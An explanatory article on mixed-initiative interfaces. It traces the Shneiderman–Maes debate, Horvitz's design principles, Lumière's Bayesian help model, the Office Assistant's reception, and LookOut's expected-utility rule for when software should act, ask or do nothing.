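# Decision-theoretic mixed-initiative interfaces: when software should act, ask or do nothing

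## The problem and the debate it came from

In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can start the next step of a shared task. For example, suppose a user opens an email from a colleague that says, "Could we talk about the budget on Tuesday at three?" A program that can find dates in text could add the meeting to the user's calendar, ask whether the user wants an appointment, or do nothing.

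Each of these can go wrong. The program may create an appointment that the user doesn't intend to keep or has already moved to another time by phone, and the new calendar window may cover the text they were reading. The user then has to notice what happened, work out why, and undo it. If they don't notice, the false appointment stays in the calendar. Asking still interrupts the user's reading, even though it seems safer, and it gains nothing when the answer was obvious. The harm from doing nothing is easier to overlook, but a user who did want the appointment must open the calendar, find the right Tuesday, and type in the time and subject, or else forget the meeting.

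The best option depends on what the user wants, which the program can only guess. In the late 1990s Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research treated the choice as a decision under uncertainty, and they built LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook email program, around this problem. The wider field became known as mixed-initiative interaction, and most of its difficulty is in deciding when the person or the computer should contribute. In her introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues (1999), Marti Hearst described it as a flexible strategy in which person and computer each contribute what they do best at the most appropriate time.

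The problem has come back with language model agents, language models that use tools to carry out tasks such as running code or sending messages. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) present these products as a revival of a 1990s argument. They watched 31 people who were new to such agents try two commercial ones. Most participants finished the tasks, which the researchers had picked to be easy. But participants also ran into agents that presumed users' trust before earning it, and that communicated more than users could comfortably follow.

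### Control against delegation

In the 1990s, researchers argued about whether software should take such steps at all. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the question publicly at two user interface conferences in early 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interaction in which the user performs each operation on visible objects, such as dragging a file into a folder, and the software does nothing unasked. His main example was FilmFinder, which displayed some 1,500 films as colored points on a chart of year against popularity. The user moved a slider to limit the length or pressed a button to choose a category, and the display changed within a tenth of a second. In a similar chart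 of 4,700 young offenders, odd yellow lines turned out to be groups of people whom the police had arrested in drug raids on a single day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate a pattern like that, though people see it at once.

Shneiderman's deeper reason was that users need to predict what software will do. A user who knows what each action will do can plan, explore and step back from mistakes. Software that acts on its own inferences takes this ability away, even if it is usually right. Shneiderman (1997) wrote in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* that after a surprising change, users must stop to see what has happened, and they may be unable to foresee the next change or get back to where they were. On this view, a wrong guess takes time to undo and also makes users trust the right guesses less. Shneiderman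 thought that consulting users first would help, but that the questions could still disrupt their thinking and annoy them.

Shneiderman cared at least as much about responsibility. When the user has started every step, it is fairly clear who is responsible for the result. He complained that agent designers avoided the subject and seldom gave users a way to monitor what an agent was doing. As evidence, he cited pilots who switch off automatic systems they cannot predict, and failed products such as Microsoft Bob, which used cartoon characters as on-screen partners. These examples are anecdotes, and a product can fail for many reasons. They also fall short of the standard he set in closing, when he pleaded with the audience to study real users doing real tasks.

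Maes argued for interface agents. She defined a software agent as a program that knows an individual user's habits, takes initiative, keeps running while the user does something else, and adapts as the user's interests change. In a 1994 article that Elon University excerpts in a collection of predictions, she had objected that direct manipulation requires the user to start every task and monitor every event. That was bearable when one person had put every file on the machine. By 1997 the Web was changing constantly without any action by the user, many new users had no training, and users had more and more to keep track of. Maes argued that people delegate when their workload gets too high, and she saw no other solution for computer users.

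Maes's best argument was about car repair. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still would not fix it. Direct manipulation does not solve this problem, because a better display makes a task easier but still leaves the user to do it. A display also does little for people who would never think to look. Maes also denied that delegation means giving up all control. With Kasbah, one of her group's agents, the seller of a used CD could set an asking price of $12, a minimum of $9 and a deadline two months away, and the agent would haggle within those limits.

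Some of the disagreement arose because Maes and Shneiderman had different kinds of task in mind, as Maes pointed out. Shneiderman worked mostly with professional users and well-ordered data, while Maes worked mostly with occasional users and the Web. Maes had also chosen applications where errors do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. If an agent suggests the wrong web page, the user loses only the time it takes to glance at it. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said that she had been working on less critical things, and Shneiderman answered that in an emergency people can do only what they have rehearsed.

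By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman were closer than its title suggests. Maes called the two approaches complementary and said that users must be able to bypass the agent. This was consistent with her 1994 article, quoted in Brandeis University's course notes *Agents*, which described "indirect management" as a cooperative process in which the human and the computer both initiate. Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point. He accepted that adaptive algorithms could run out of sight, as an engine controller adjusts to temperature while the driver presses the pedal, so long as the part the user deals with stays predictable. The narrower question that remained was whether software may start a visible step that the user did not request. Maes would allow it where errors do little harm and the user can take back control. Neither offered a way to work out whether such a step was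 worth taking for a particular message at a particular moment.

### Horvitz's proposal

Horvitz (1999) took up that question in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. He warned against using complex reasoning to make up for a fundamentally poor design, but also against rejecting automation that would save users significant effort. He argued that agents had failed because they guessed badly at users' goals, took too little account of the costs of acting, acted at bad moments, and gave users too few ways to steer them or correct their results. Designers can work on each of these problems without giving up on software that takes the initiative.

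In Horvitz's design, the automated service works on the same visible objects as the user. For the email about the budget, the software opens the ordinary appointment form and fills in its best guess, and the user edits, saves or closes the form. If the hour is wrong, the user only has to correct it in a form they already know. The software also has to decide whether to open the form at all. An autonomous action is a step the software takes without the user's request or approval, and Horvitz's rule was that software should take one only when the expected result for the user is better than if it did nothing.

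This largely meets Shneiderman's demand for visible and reversible operations. It does less to help users predict what the software will do, because whether the form appears depends on an estimate that the user did not make. Researchers are still working on how to combine agents with direct manipulation. Henry Lieberman, who built one of the agents that Maes described in 1997, helped organize a workshop on the subject in 2025. In the workshop outline, *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)*, Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu (2025) argue that better algorithms alone will not fix the unpredictable outputs of language models, and that interface design must be part of the solution.

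### Expected utility

The comparison between acting and doing nothing uses three ideas from decision theory. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely something is. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person concerned. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a woman walking home past a shop cannot remember whether she has any milk. She puts the chance that it has run out at 0.3. Walking on and finding milk at home would be the best outcome, so she gives it 100, and walking on and finding none would be the worst, at 0. Buying milk that she needs gets 90, since the errand takes a few minutes. Buying milk that she does not need gets 70, since some of it will go sour. Then:

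- buying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 70 = 76;
- walking on has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70.

She should buy the milk, even though she probably has some. If the chance that it has run out were only 0.2, the figures would be 74 and 80, and she should walk on.

The email program faces the same kind of choice, except that the unknown is whether the user wants an appointment rather than whether the fridge is empty. The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate. The program needs a sensible probability that the user wants an appointment, which it cannot observe directly. It also needs the user's own utilities, which change from minute to minute. A window that hardly matters to someone browsing idly is a nuisance to someone halfway through writing a difficult paragraph.

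Horvitz had already applied such methods for people with much less time to spare. *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems* (Cooper, Horvitz and Curry, 1988) describes a prototype that inferred a pilot's current goal so that the cockpit could show the right information. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) describes a system used from 1993 by flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center. When a Space Shuttle's propulsion system showed signs of a fault, it gave them a list of possible actions ranked by expected utility. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes work that applied the approach to ordinary office software and led to Microsoft's Office Assistant.

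### The twelve principles

Horvitz's 1999 paper offers twelve principles as design advice for mixed-initiative interfaces and illustrates them with LookOut. He reported no comparison between people who worked with such a system and people who worked without one, so the paper does not provide the evidence Shneiderman had asked for. Shneiderman could have accepted the first principle, which is a condition on all the others: automation must offer genuine value over what the user could achieve by direct manipulation (1).

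Software should treat its idea of what the user wants as uncertain (2), and choose what to do by weighing costs and benefits given that uncertainty (4). It should ask the user when a doubt matters, while taking into account that needless questions are a bother (5). It should also match the precision of its help to how much it knows (8). If a colleague proposes to meet "sometime next week", the software can open the calendar at that week and leave the day and hour to the user. This last principle gives the software many smaller steps between creating the appointment and staying silent, which help somewhat if the guess is right and do little harm if it is wrong.

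Software should consider what the user is attending to, and compare helping now with helping later, when the help will distract less (3). An appointment form that annoys the user two seconds after the message opens may be welcome once they have read to the end. Much of the socially appropriate behavior that Horvitz called for (10) also concerns timing, specifically when to speak and when to withdraw. His model was a courteous butler who notices that someone is too busy to answer. Shneiderman had named the butler-like helper as a stock figure in agent designers' scenarios. But the principle does not require a face or a voice, and Maes herself had said that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible.

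Users should be able to recover easily from the software's wrong guesses. They need quick ways to start the service when the software has failed to offer it, and to stop it when it should not have begun (6). Designers should keep the disruption from poor guesses small, for instance by making an offer disappear if the user ignores it (7). Users should also be able to complete or correct whatever the software produces (9).

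These three principles also change the calculation. Suppose the shop takes back unopened cartons, so that buying unneeded milk now rates 85 instead of 70. At a probability of 0.2, buying has an expected rating of 86, compared with 80 for walking on, so the woman who was right to pass the shop should now go in. Likewise, when a designer makes mistakes easy to undo, the software has good reason to act on weaker evidence. This applies only to mistakes the user can undo, such as a draft in their own calendar, and mostly not to an invitation that has already reached ten colleagues.

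Under Horvitz's last two principles, software should remember recent interactions, so that the user can refer back to them naturally, as in "move that meeting to Thursday" (11), and keep learning about the user's goals and needs by observation (12). On learning, Horvitz was closest to Maes, whose group was building agents that watched a user, detected patterns and automated them, as MIT News reported in 1995. Shneiderman's objection is also strongest here. Learning should improve the program's guesses, but the program may then treat the same kind of message differently in March than in January, and a user who had worked out when to expect the form has to work it out again. One remedy is to let people see what the software has concluded about them. Maes was already advising designers in 1997 to make the user model available to the user, but none of the twelve principles requires it.

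## Inferring what the user wants: Lumière and the Office Assistant

The Lumière project, which Horvitz and his colleagues started in 1993, tried to estimate from users' behavior what they were trying to do and how likely they were to want help. Its main prototype, Lumière/Excel, ran alongside the Excel spreadsheet program. It tracked the user's actions, kept estimating what they might need, and opened a small help window when they seemed likely enough to want help. The team first showed a version to Microsoft's Office division in January 1994.

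Three years later Microsoft released Office 97 with the Office Assistant, the animated paperclip that people came to call Clippy. Many users hated it. The Assistant descended from Lumière, but whether its failure is evidence against Lumière's method depends on which parts of Lumière Microsoft used.

### Experts in the next room

Before building a model, Horvitz and colleagues wanted to know how well people could do the same job. With psychologists at Microsoft's usability laboratory, they ran a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software. Users with different levels of skill in Excel worked through spreadsheet tasks. The researchers told them that an experimental help system would follow what they did, sometimes guess how to help, and show its advice on a second monitor. In fact, Excel experts in another room, out of earshot, watched a copy of the user's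 screen and typed the advice. The experts did not know what the tasks were. Users and experts both thought aloud while the researchers videotaped them.

The experts could work out what users were trying to do, but they found it hard. They were usually unsure what the user's goal was and whether a given piece of advice would help. Sometimes the goal suddenly became clear after a period of confusion.

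Bad advice misled both the users and the expert who gave it. Users knew that the system was experimental, yet they tended to read its advice carefully and often took it seriously. When the advice missed the point, they often got distracted and started trying the features it described. The expert saw this, took it as confirmation of the original guess, and sent more advice of the same kind. For example, a user who wants to sort a column might receive a tip about charts and open the chart menu to see whether the tip is relevant. The expert could then conclude that the user wants a chart.

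Software can make the same mistake. If a program has just recommended charts, the user is likely to open the chart menu whatever their goal is, so the visit is only weak evidence of what they want. A model that doesn't account for the program's earlier advice will count the visit as fresh evidence and assign a higher probability to a wrong guess. The experts in the study improved with practice, learning to offer less advice, word it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."), and break it into small steps.

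Horvitz and colleagues reported these findings without saying how many people took part or how often the experts guessed right, so the study shows that these errors happen but not how common they are. It still gives a rough idea of how hard the problem is, because the experts could see the whole screen and understood what was on it, while software in 1994 had much less information.

### From clicks to observations

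The study also suggested signs of difficulty that the software should look for. Users who are lost tend to search by opening several menus, scrolling around, or clicking on parts of the screen that do nothing. They also stop suddenly after a burst of activity, linger over one object, undo what they have just done, or open a dialog box and close it without using it. Some get the right result by a long route when a shortcut exists. The document's content also offers clues, although the first versions of Lumière made little attempt to interpret it.

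Excel gave other programs no access to most of this, so the Lumière researchers had to work with the Excel developers on a special version. It passed on some of the user's mouse and keyboard actions, including which menus and dialog boxes the user opened and which cells or charts they selected. These events mean little one at a time. Opening a menu is normal, but opening four in ten seconds without choosing anything suggests that the user cannot find something.

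The team therefore wrote a small language for describing patterns of events over time. Designers could use it to count events within a period, require several events to occur in a certain order, or detect that the user had done nothing for some number of seconds. The researchers combined these pieces into observations with names such as "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". In the patent *Intelligent user assistance facility*, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues give the example of a user who selects a bar chart and then does nothing for more than ten seconds. The software records this as a single observation, which raises its estimate of the probability that the user is having trouble changing the chart. Because people work at different speeds, the language could also adjust time intervals to match the rate at which a person gave commands.

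### Updating a probability

Lumière used a Bayesian network to turn these observations into probabilities. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which points stand for uncertain quantities and arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others. The arrows never form a loop. Each point has a table of probabilities for its possible values, given the values of the points whose arrows lead into it. Together the tables determine the probability of every combination of values. Once the software observes some of the quantities, it can calculate probabilities for the rest, including by reasoning backward from effects to causes.

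In one small part of Lumière's network, the user's expertise and the difficulty of the task affect whether the user would welcome help. That in turn affects whether the user searches through menus and whether they pause. Distraction also affects whether they pause, because people stop working when something unrelated interrupts them.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a spreadsheet user would welcome help in 100 of 1,000 moments. Before the software has any evidence, the probability that the user would welcome help is therefore 10%. The user has just searched through menus in 60 of those 100 moments (60%) and in 90 of the other 900 (10%). If the software detects a menu search, the probability that the user would welcome help is 60 out of 150, or 40%.

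Then the user pauses. Suppose that users pause in half of the moments when they would welcome help and in a fifth of the others, whether or not they have searched the menus. A pause then occurs in 30 of the 60 moments when help would be welcome and in 18 of the 90 when it would not. The probability that the user would welcome help rises to 30 out of 48, or about 63%.

Now suppose the software can also tell that a phone is ringing, and that a ringing phone makes people pause 90% of the time whether or not they want help. The pause is then no evidence that the user wants help, so the probability that they do stays at 40%. A fixed rule such as "offer help after a menu search and a pause" would offer help anyway.

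The starting figure matters as much as the evidence. If users welcomed help in only 1% of moments, the same search and pause would raise the probability to just 13%. Most users who looked lost would not want help, because users who didn't want help would far outnumber those who did.

Lumière/Excel's model covered about 40 problems users might have with the program. It calculated the probability of each problem and, separately, the probability that the user would like help at that moment. The state of the document could change these probabilities a great deal. In an example from the patent, the probability that a user needed a particular kind of help rose from 0.001, based on their background and history, to 0.04 when the calculation also included the context in which they were working.

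Lumière's rankings also depended on the user's skill. In another example, it processed the same actions with two user profiles. It ranked help with fonts and advanced formatting highest for an expert, and help with basic work on rows and columns highest for a novice. Lumière could record the tasks a user had completed and the help topics they had read, and use that record in later sessions.

Most of the probabilities in these models came from experts' judgments, not from counts of what users did, so they may not be well calibrated. Probabilities are well calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. A network can follow the rules of probability perfectly and still be badly calibrated if its inputs are poor. Horvitz and colleagues did not report how often users had the problems that Lumière/Excel ranked highest, or how often they wanted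 help when the software assigned that a high probability. They listed learning the models from usage records as work in progress.

### Letting old evidence fade

A menu search five seconds ago is a better guide to what the user wants now than one from five minutes ago. The most thorough way to account for this is to repeat the whole network for each moment and add arrows from the user's goals at one moment to their goals at the next. Horvitz and colleagues studied such models, but the calculations can take too long for a waiting user, and experts have to supply many more probabilities.

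As a shortcut, Lumière/Excel estimated only the user's present goal and gave less weight to observations as they got older. Experts decided how long each observation should keep its full weight and how that weight should then fall, for instance in a straight line or by half after a certain number of user actions. In the patent's example, a pause on a selected chart counts fully for five seconds and then fades until, at fifteen seconds, the software treats it as if it had not happened.

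With the same fading applied to the invented menu search, the probability that the user would welcome help is 40% for five seconds. After fifteen seconds the software treats the user as someone who has not been searching the menus, which is different from having no information about whether they have. In the 1,000 moments, that describes 40 of the 100 in which the user would welcome help and 810 of the 900 in which they would not, so the probability falls to 40 out of 850, or just under 5%. It is reasonable for this to be lower than the 10% at the start, since a person who has not searched the menus is probably getting on fine.

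Reducing the weight of evidence as time passes can cause errors when the user is interrupted. Suppose someone stops searching because a colleague walks in, then returns to the same problem five minutes later. By then the software has discarded the evidence, although the user's problem has not changed. Measuring an observation's age in user actions avoids this error, because the user took no actions while talking. This works less well when someone issues thirty quick commands that all belong to one problem.

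### Adding the user's words

Users could also type a question, and this was often the best evidence of all. At the time, a person who asked Excel about "a graph" might find nothing, because the help index listed only "chart". Heckerman and Horvitz (1998), in *Inferring Informational Goals from Free-Text Queries*, treated the words of a question as symptoms and the user's problem as the disease to be diagnosed. For each problem g they calculated

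p(g | question) ∝ p(g) × ∏ p(t | g) × ∏ (1 − p(u | g)).

Here p(g) is the probability of problem g before the user types anything. The first product multiplies the probabilities that a person with problem g would use each known word t that appears in the question. The second multiplies the probabilities that such a person would leave out each known word u that does not appear. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The software divides each result by the total for all the problems so that the probabilities add up to 1.

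This works only under strong simplifying assumptions. The user has one problem at a time, word order does not matter, words outside the system's vocabulary do not count, and, for a given problem, using one word makes no other word more or less likely. These assumptions do not match how people write. Because the system ignores word order, a question about moving the text but not the chart gets the same answer as one about moving the chart but not the text.

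Heckerman and Horvitz fixed some of these problems by hand. They grouped words that people use in the same way, such as "delete", "erase" and "get rid of". They also found that small words carry information. Someone who writes "this chart" probably has a chart already, while someone who writes "a chart" may want to make one. Taking account of this stopped the system from recommending help on creating charts to people who wanted to change them.

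The first version used about 600 terms. Microsoft then expanded the method into the Answer Wizard, the help search in Office 95. Its model for Word had over 1,000 topics, 5,000 terms and 145,000 links between them. Specialists rated how likely each term was for each linked topic on a scale from 1 to 13, and a full-time specialist finished about 40 topics a week. At that rate, the Word model would take one person roughly half a year, not counting translation into twelve other languages.

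The developers required a good answer among the top five for at least 99% of test questions. Real users, who could rephrase a question up to three times, got a good answer in the top five for about 75% of their questions. Heckerman and Horvitz attributed many of the failures to users who typed one vague word. That is a fair explanation, but typing one vague word is a normal way to use a search box. These are the only accuracy figures for any part of the system, and they concern questions that users chose to ask.

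Lumière/Excel combined the user's words with their actions by multiplying the probabilities inferred from each, using a weight to control how much each set counted. In a demonstration described in the patent, a user who had been working on a spreadsheet's layout asked, "How do I make this look prettier?" The question alone was ambiguous, but combined with the user's actions, it moved automatic formatting to the top of the list, above alignment, borders and fonts. Multiplying the probabilities is an approximation. If both sets already reflect how common each problem is, multiplying them counts this twice and ranks common problems too high.

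### The help window

Lumière/Excel opened a small window with its best guesses about what the user needed whenever the probability that the user would like help passed a threshold. In one demonstration, the user searched through several menus, then selected the whole spreadsheet and paused. According to the patent, the probability that the user needed help rose from 26% to 89%, and the window appeared with suggestions about formatting cells, checking spelling and performing calculations, all of which people do to entire sheets.

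Users could set the threshold for unrequested offers with a "volume control" that appeared with each one. Horvitz, in *Lumiere Project*, an account on his own website, says they could slide it toward "bother me less" or "bother me more". The window containing the offer did not take over the keyboard, so users could keep typing into the spreadsheet. If they ignored the window, it displayed "Sorry for the Bother..." in its title bar and closed. Lumière/Excel then made no further offer until its estimate of the most likely topics had changed.

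This design reflects the Wizard of Oz findings by allowing for many wrong offers and limiting the harm each one does. It is still much simpler than comparing expected utilities, because a single threshold treats a tip that would save five seconds the same as one that would save an hour if the user is equally likely to want help. In principle, the right threshold depends on the benefits and drawbacks of each offer, and the team also experimented with setting it that way. They also tried calculating when a question to the user would be worth asking, but Lumière/Excel itself only monitored the user and waited for them to type.

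### What Microsoft shipped

The Office Assistant had a much broader scope than Lumière/Excel but used much less evidence about what the user was doing. Horvitz and colleagues described these differences in 1998, when the Assistant was still on by default in a current product.

| | Lumière/Excel prototype | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems covered | About 40, in Excel | Up to thousands in each program |
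| User's actions | Patterns of events over time | A few simple and recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with the user's actions | Interpreted from the words alone |
| Record of the user's skill | Kept between sessions | None |
| When the probabilistic model offers help | On request, or when the probability passes the user's threshold | On request only |

Most importantly, as the last row shows, Microsoft did not use Lumière's method for deciding when to offer help unasked, either as a probability threshold or as an expected-utility calculation. The Bayesian part of the Assistant did nothing until the user clicked on the character or asked for help.

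The paperclip appeared unasked because, according to Horvitz, the Office team added "a relatively simple rule-based system" that brought the character forward with tips. He writes that when he and his colleagues heard of the plan, they worried that users would find it distracting. Horvitz has an interest in this version of events, since it puts the blame on somebody else's component.

However, other sources support him. Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997), published within months of the product's release, reports that the Assistant uses Bayesian inference to interpret questions, but that its periodic tips are "essentially randomly generated". Microsoft's documentation for programmers, *Assistant Object Members*, also separates the two functions. One setting controls the help topics that the Assistant guesses when the user clicks on it or presses F1, while separate settings control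 tips about features, the mouse and keyboard shortcuts.

The Assistant's most notorious tip came from a very simple rule. When a user started a new Word document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant displayed a message saying that they seemed to be writing a letter. Users who accepted its help got a complicated series of screens full of options that most of them never used. Steven Sinofsky, who led the design of Office 97, describes this tip in a chapter on Clippy in his memoir *Hardcore Software* and calls it "really the mistake".

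He thinks the researchers share the blame. He complains that the Microsoft researcher behind the Bayesian technology later told *The Economist* that the trouble came from using too little of it, when the Assistant was as much the researchers' work as his own team's. In his view, the hardest part was deciding when the Assistant should appear, and the artificial intelligence approach "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many possible decisions at any moment.

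Sinofsky's earlier post on a Microsoft blog, *More about learning from the past*, fits Horvitz's account better. In it, he says the Assistant used probabilistic reasoning to suggest help based on recent actions when the user clicked on the character, and to match typed questions to topics. Neither use made the character appear. The two men may therefore agree on what shipped but disagree on whether Lumière's way of timing its offers was ever good enough to ship.

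### Why people disliked it

Users complained at once. Salon collected remarks from an online discussion group whose members called the characters "obnoxious", "pesky" and "too cutesy". One wrote that they were already irritated by the time they pressed the Help button, and that a winking, grinning animation felt like a slap in the face. This user had asked for help, so better timing would not have satisfied them.

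Sinofsky told Salon that such comments came from an unrepresentative group and that feedback had been overwhelmingly positive. A later estimate from Chris Pratley, a Microsoft manager, was less favorable. The blog post *clippy and user experience* (2004) quotes him as saying that reactions were split about evenly between love and hate. Pratley argued that pleasing half of the users is not enough when many of the others feel strongly negative. The quoted passage gives no source for the split, so it is best read as an insider's impression.

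The hostility came despite extensive testing. Sinofsky writes that his team did more usability research on the Assistant than on any earlier feature, in several countries, and that people in the tests praised it more often than most would now believe. One likely reason for the difference is repetition. The letter tip may even charm a person who sees it once in a laboratory, when it is new, but an office worker who writes letters every day keeps getting the same offer long after it has stopped being useful.

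Luke Swartz, a Stanford student, studied why people disliked the Office Assistant. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* reports that he interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different on-screen helpers. His thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, found that people's responses depended on how the software labeled its helper, whether the helper looked like a character, and whether it behaved politely. He concluded that the paperclip's main fault was its unrequested tip about writing letters, and that such helpers should leave users feeling in control and follow human etiquette. Some of the people he studied did find the Assistant helpful, or at least entertaining.

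Swartz also found that people were confused about what the Assistant did. *About why people hate Clippy* (2009), another blog post, quotes his observation that beginners, who were supposed to benefit most, were unsure of its purpose. Fairly experienced users blamed it for things that Word did by itself, such as automatic formatting, so some of the anger at the paperclip was about other automatic features. Virginia Postrel had made a related argument in Forbes ASAP's *Feature Creature* (1998), while the product was new. She thought that Word drove people crazy by presuming to know what they wanted, and that critics were wrong to blame the cartoon. Her example was Word turning a paragraph into an outline because the user had typed "A."

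Microsoft withdrew the Assistant in stages. In an April press release, Microsoft (2001) announced that Office XP, due on May 31, would have it turned off by default. The company said Office XP was so easy to use that nobody needed the paperclip any more. Pratley's explanation, that too many people strongly disliked it, is easier to believe. Users could still switch it on until Office 2007, which no longer offered it, according to a University of Pittsburgh guide.

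### Does the failure refute the method?

Microsoft did not apply Horvitz's rule for autonomous actions to the letter tip, so the tip's failure can't refute the rule. The tip appeared whenever the user typed a certain pattern, regardless of how little it would help them or how often they had already turned it down.

The letter tip shows why the rule has more than one part. Someone who types "Dear Ms. Lopez" is almost certainly writing a letter, so the software usually identified the goal correctly, but it didn't estimate whether the person wanted help. In Lumière, Horvitz's team had distinguished goals from needs and calculated a separate probability that the user would welcome an offer of help. A model that also kept a record of the user's skill could have inferred that someone who had written forty letters did not need instructions for the next one.

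How much the tip interrupted users also mattered. Sinofsky recalls that his team thought the tip was acceptable because Word already made the same suggestion in a yellow bar across the top of the screen. The bar relied on the same inference but did not attract the same widespread ridicule. Users seem to have objected less to the guess than to having an animated character announce it.

None of this is evidence that Lumière would have succeeded. Sinofsky's judgment that the technology was inadequate deserves some weight, because his team had to make it work in every Office program, on the computers of 1997, for millions of people. The prototype covered 40 problems in one program, a special version of Excel, and depended on probabilities that experts had supplied by hand. The Wizard of Oz study is another reason for doubt. If experts watching the whole screen were usually unsure what the user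 wanted, a well-calibrated program should usually have been unsure too. With a sensible threshold, it would have stayed quiet most of the time, which would have annoyed fewer people but also helped fewer.

Defenders of the method can correctly reply that Microsoft left the important parts out of Office 97, but this is convincing only if someone shows that the missing parts make a difference. Otherwise the same reply could excuse any failure, since no product includes every part of a theory. The obvious test would give people the same advice either timed by Lumière's probabilities, timed by simple rules like those in Office 97, or only on request. Horvitz and colleagues reported no such test in 1998.

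Better probabilities would still have left some complaints unresolved. Users who resented having software guess what they wanted were making Shneiderman's objection, and they might have resented a correct guess nearly as much as a wrong one. A designer can try to account for that resentment by lowering the utility of stepping in, but somebody has to measure it, and it probably differs a great deal from one user to the next. Lumière's volume control at least let users adjust for it themselves, whereas the quickest remedy for an annoyed user of Office 97 was to turn the Assistant off.

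## The rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

Lumière/Excel offered help whenever the probability that the user wanted it passed a single threshold, regardless of how much the help was worth. Horvitz's group went further with LookOut, a program that scheduled meetings from email, by comparing how much each possible response was worth to the user. LookOut offered only one service, so it had only one goal to infer, and the calculation is short enough to work through by hand.

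### From a message to a probability

When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or make an appointment because of it. It did this with a text classifier, a program that sorts documents by the words in them. Horvitz and his colleagues trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

They used a linear support vector machine, a classifier that gives each word or phrase a weight. Training finds the weights that separate the two sets of messages by the widest margin. To assess a new message, the program adds up the weights of the words and phrases in it and converts the total into a probability.

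Single words are weak evidence that someone wants to schedule something, since a word like "lunch" may refer to a past event, so the designers added their own features. *Systems and methods for directing automated services for messaging and scheduling*, Horvitz and Jacobs's patent on LookOut's method, lists phrases such as "let's meet" and "get together", and broader features such as whether the message names a day. The classifier could also use the number of recipients and whether the sender used the future tense. A message wishing Bob luck with his new venture should get a low probability, and one announcing a departmental meeting at 5 p.m. on October 23 should get a high one.

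A classifier like this assesses the message with little information about the person reading it. Two colleagues who open the same invitation would start with the same probability, even if one of them had already accepted by phone. LookOut could adapt to its user over time. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut saved the message as a relevant example, and it retrained the classifier on a schedule the user could set. Collecting these examples took no effort from the user, but some would be wrong. For example, if someone wrote their meetings in a paper diary, their behavior would train LookOut not to offer help.

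If the probability was high enough, LookOut then looked for a date and time. It counted from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. It also had rules for less exact expressions. In the patent's example, Bob writes "How about lunch on Thursday?" and the program enters "Lunch with Bob" at noon on Thursday.

When LookOut couldn't identify a day and time, it showed a longer stretch of the calendar instead of guessing. If only the hour was missing, it could show the whole day, and if the day was unclear, it could show the week. The user then made the appointment by hand.

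### Three responses

LookOut could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar or an appointment form with its best guess filled in. In its plainest automatic mode, it asked through ordinary dialog boxes. In another mode, an animated character asked aloud and listened for replies such as "sure", "do it", "nah" and "go away". The patent describes adjusting the character's manner to the probability, making it more deferential just above a threshold and more confident well above it.

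If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The wait depended on the probability that the user wanted the service, and it was longer if LookOut detected the user saying "hmm". LookOut also timed its offers using a model of how long people read a message before they turn to the calendar.

When LookOut did nothing, its icon stayed in the corner of the screen. The user could hold the cursor over the icon to see what LookOut would do, then click to have it done. If LookOut missed a chance to help, the user might therefore need only a click to get that help, provided they remembered that the icon was there.

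### Four outcomes and one threshold

Suppose first that LookOut can only act or do nothing. Let G mean that the user wants to schedule something, let A mean that the software acts, and let ¬ mean "not". Horvitz gives each of the four possible outcomes a utility. The values in this table are invented for illustration.

| Utility | Outcome | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| u(A,G) | LookOut opens the form and the user wanted it | 1 |
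| u(A,¬G) | LookOut opens the form and the user did not want it | 0 |
| u(¬A,G) | LookOut does nothing and the user wanted an appointment | 0.4 |
| u(¬A,¬G) | LookOut does nothing and the user wanted nothing | 0.9 |

The third outcome gets 0.4 because the user can still make the appointment by hand. The fourth is slightly below the first because LookOut doesn't benefit a user who needed no help.

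Let p be the probability that the user has the goal, given the message. Horvitz writes this as p(G|E), where E stands for the evidence. The expected utilities of acting and of doing nothing are

eu(A) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

eu(¬A) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G).

On a graph with p along the bottom, each of these is a straight line. Doing nothing is better at the left, where the user almost certainly wants nothing, and acting is better at the right. The lines cross at the threshold probability, p*, where the two options have equal expected utility. Setting the two expressions equal and collecting terms gives

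p* × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p*) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)].

The bracket on the left is the benefit of acting when the user wanted it, and the bracket on the right is the harm of acting when they did not. Solving for p* gives

p* = harm / (harm + benefit).

In the example, the harm is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 and the benefit is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so p* = 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.60. LookOut should open the form if the probability that the user wants an appointment is above 60%, and otherwise do nothing. The threshold is above 50% because the harm of opening an unwanted form is greater than the benefit of opening a wanted one.

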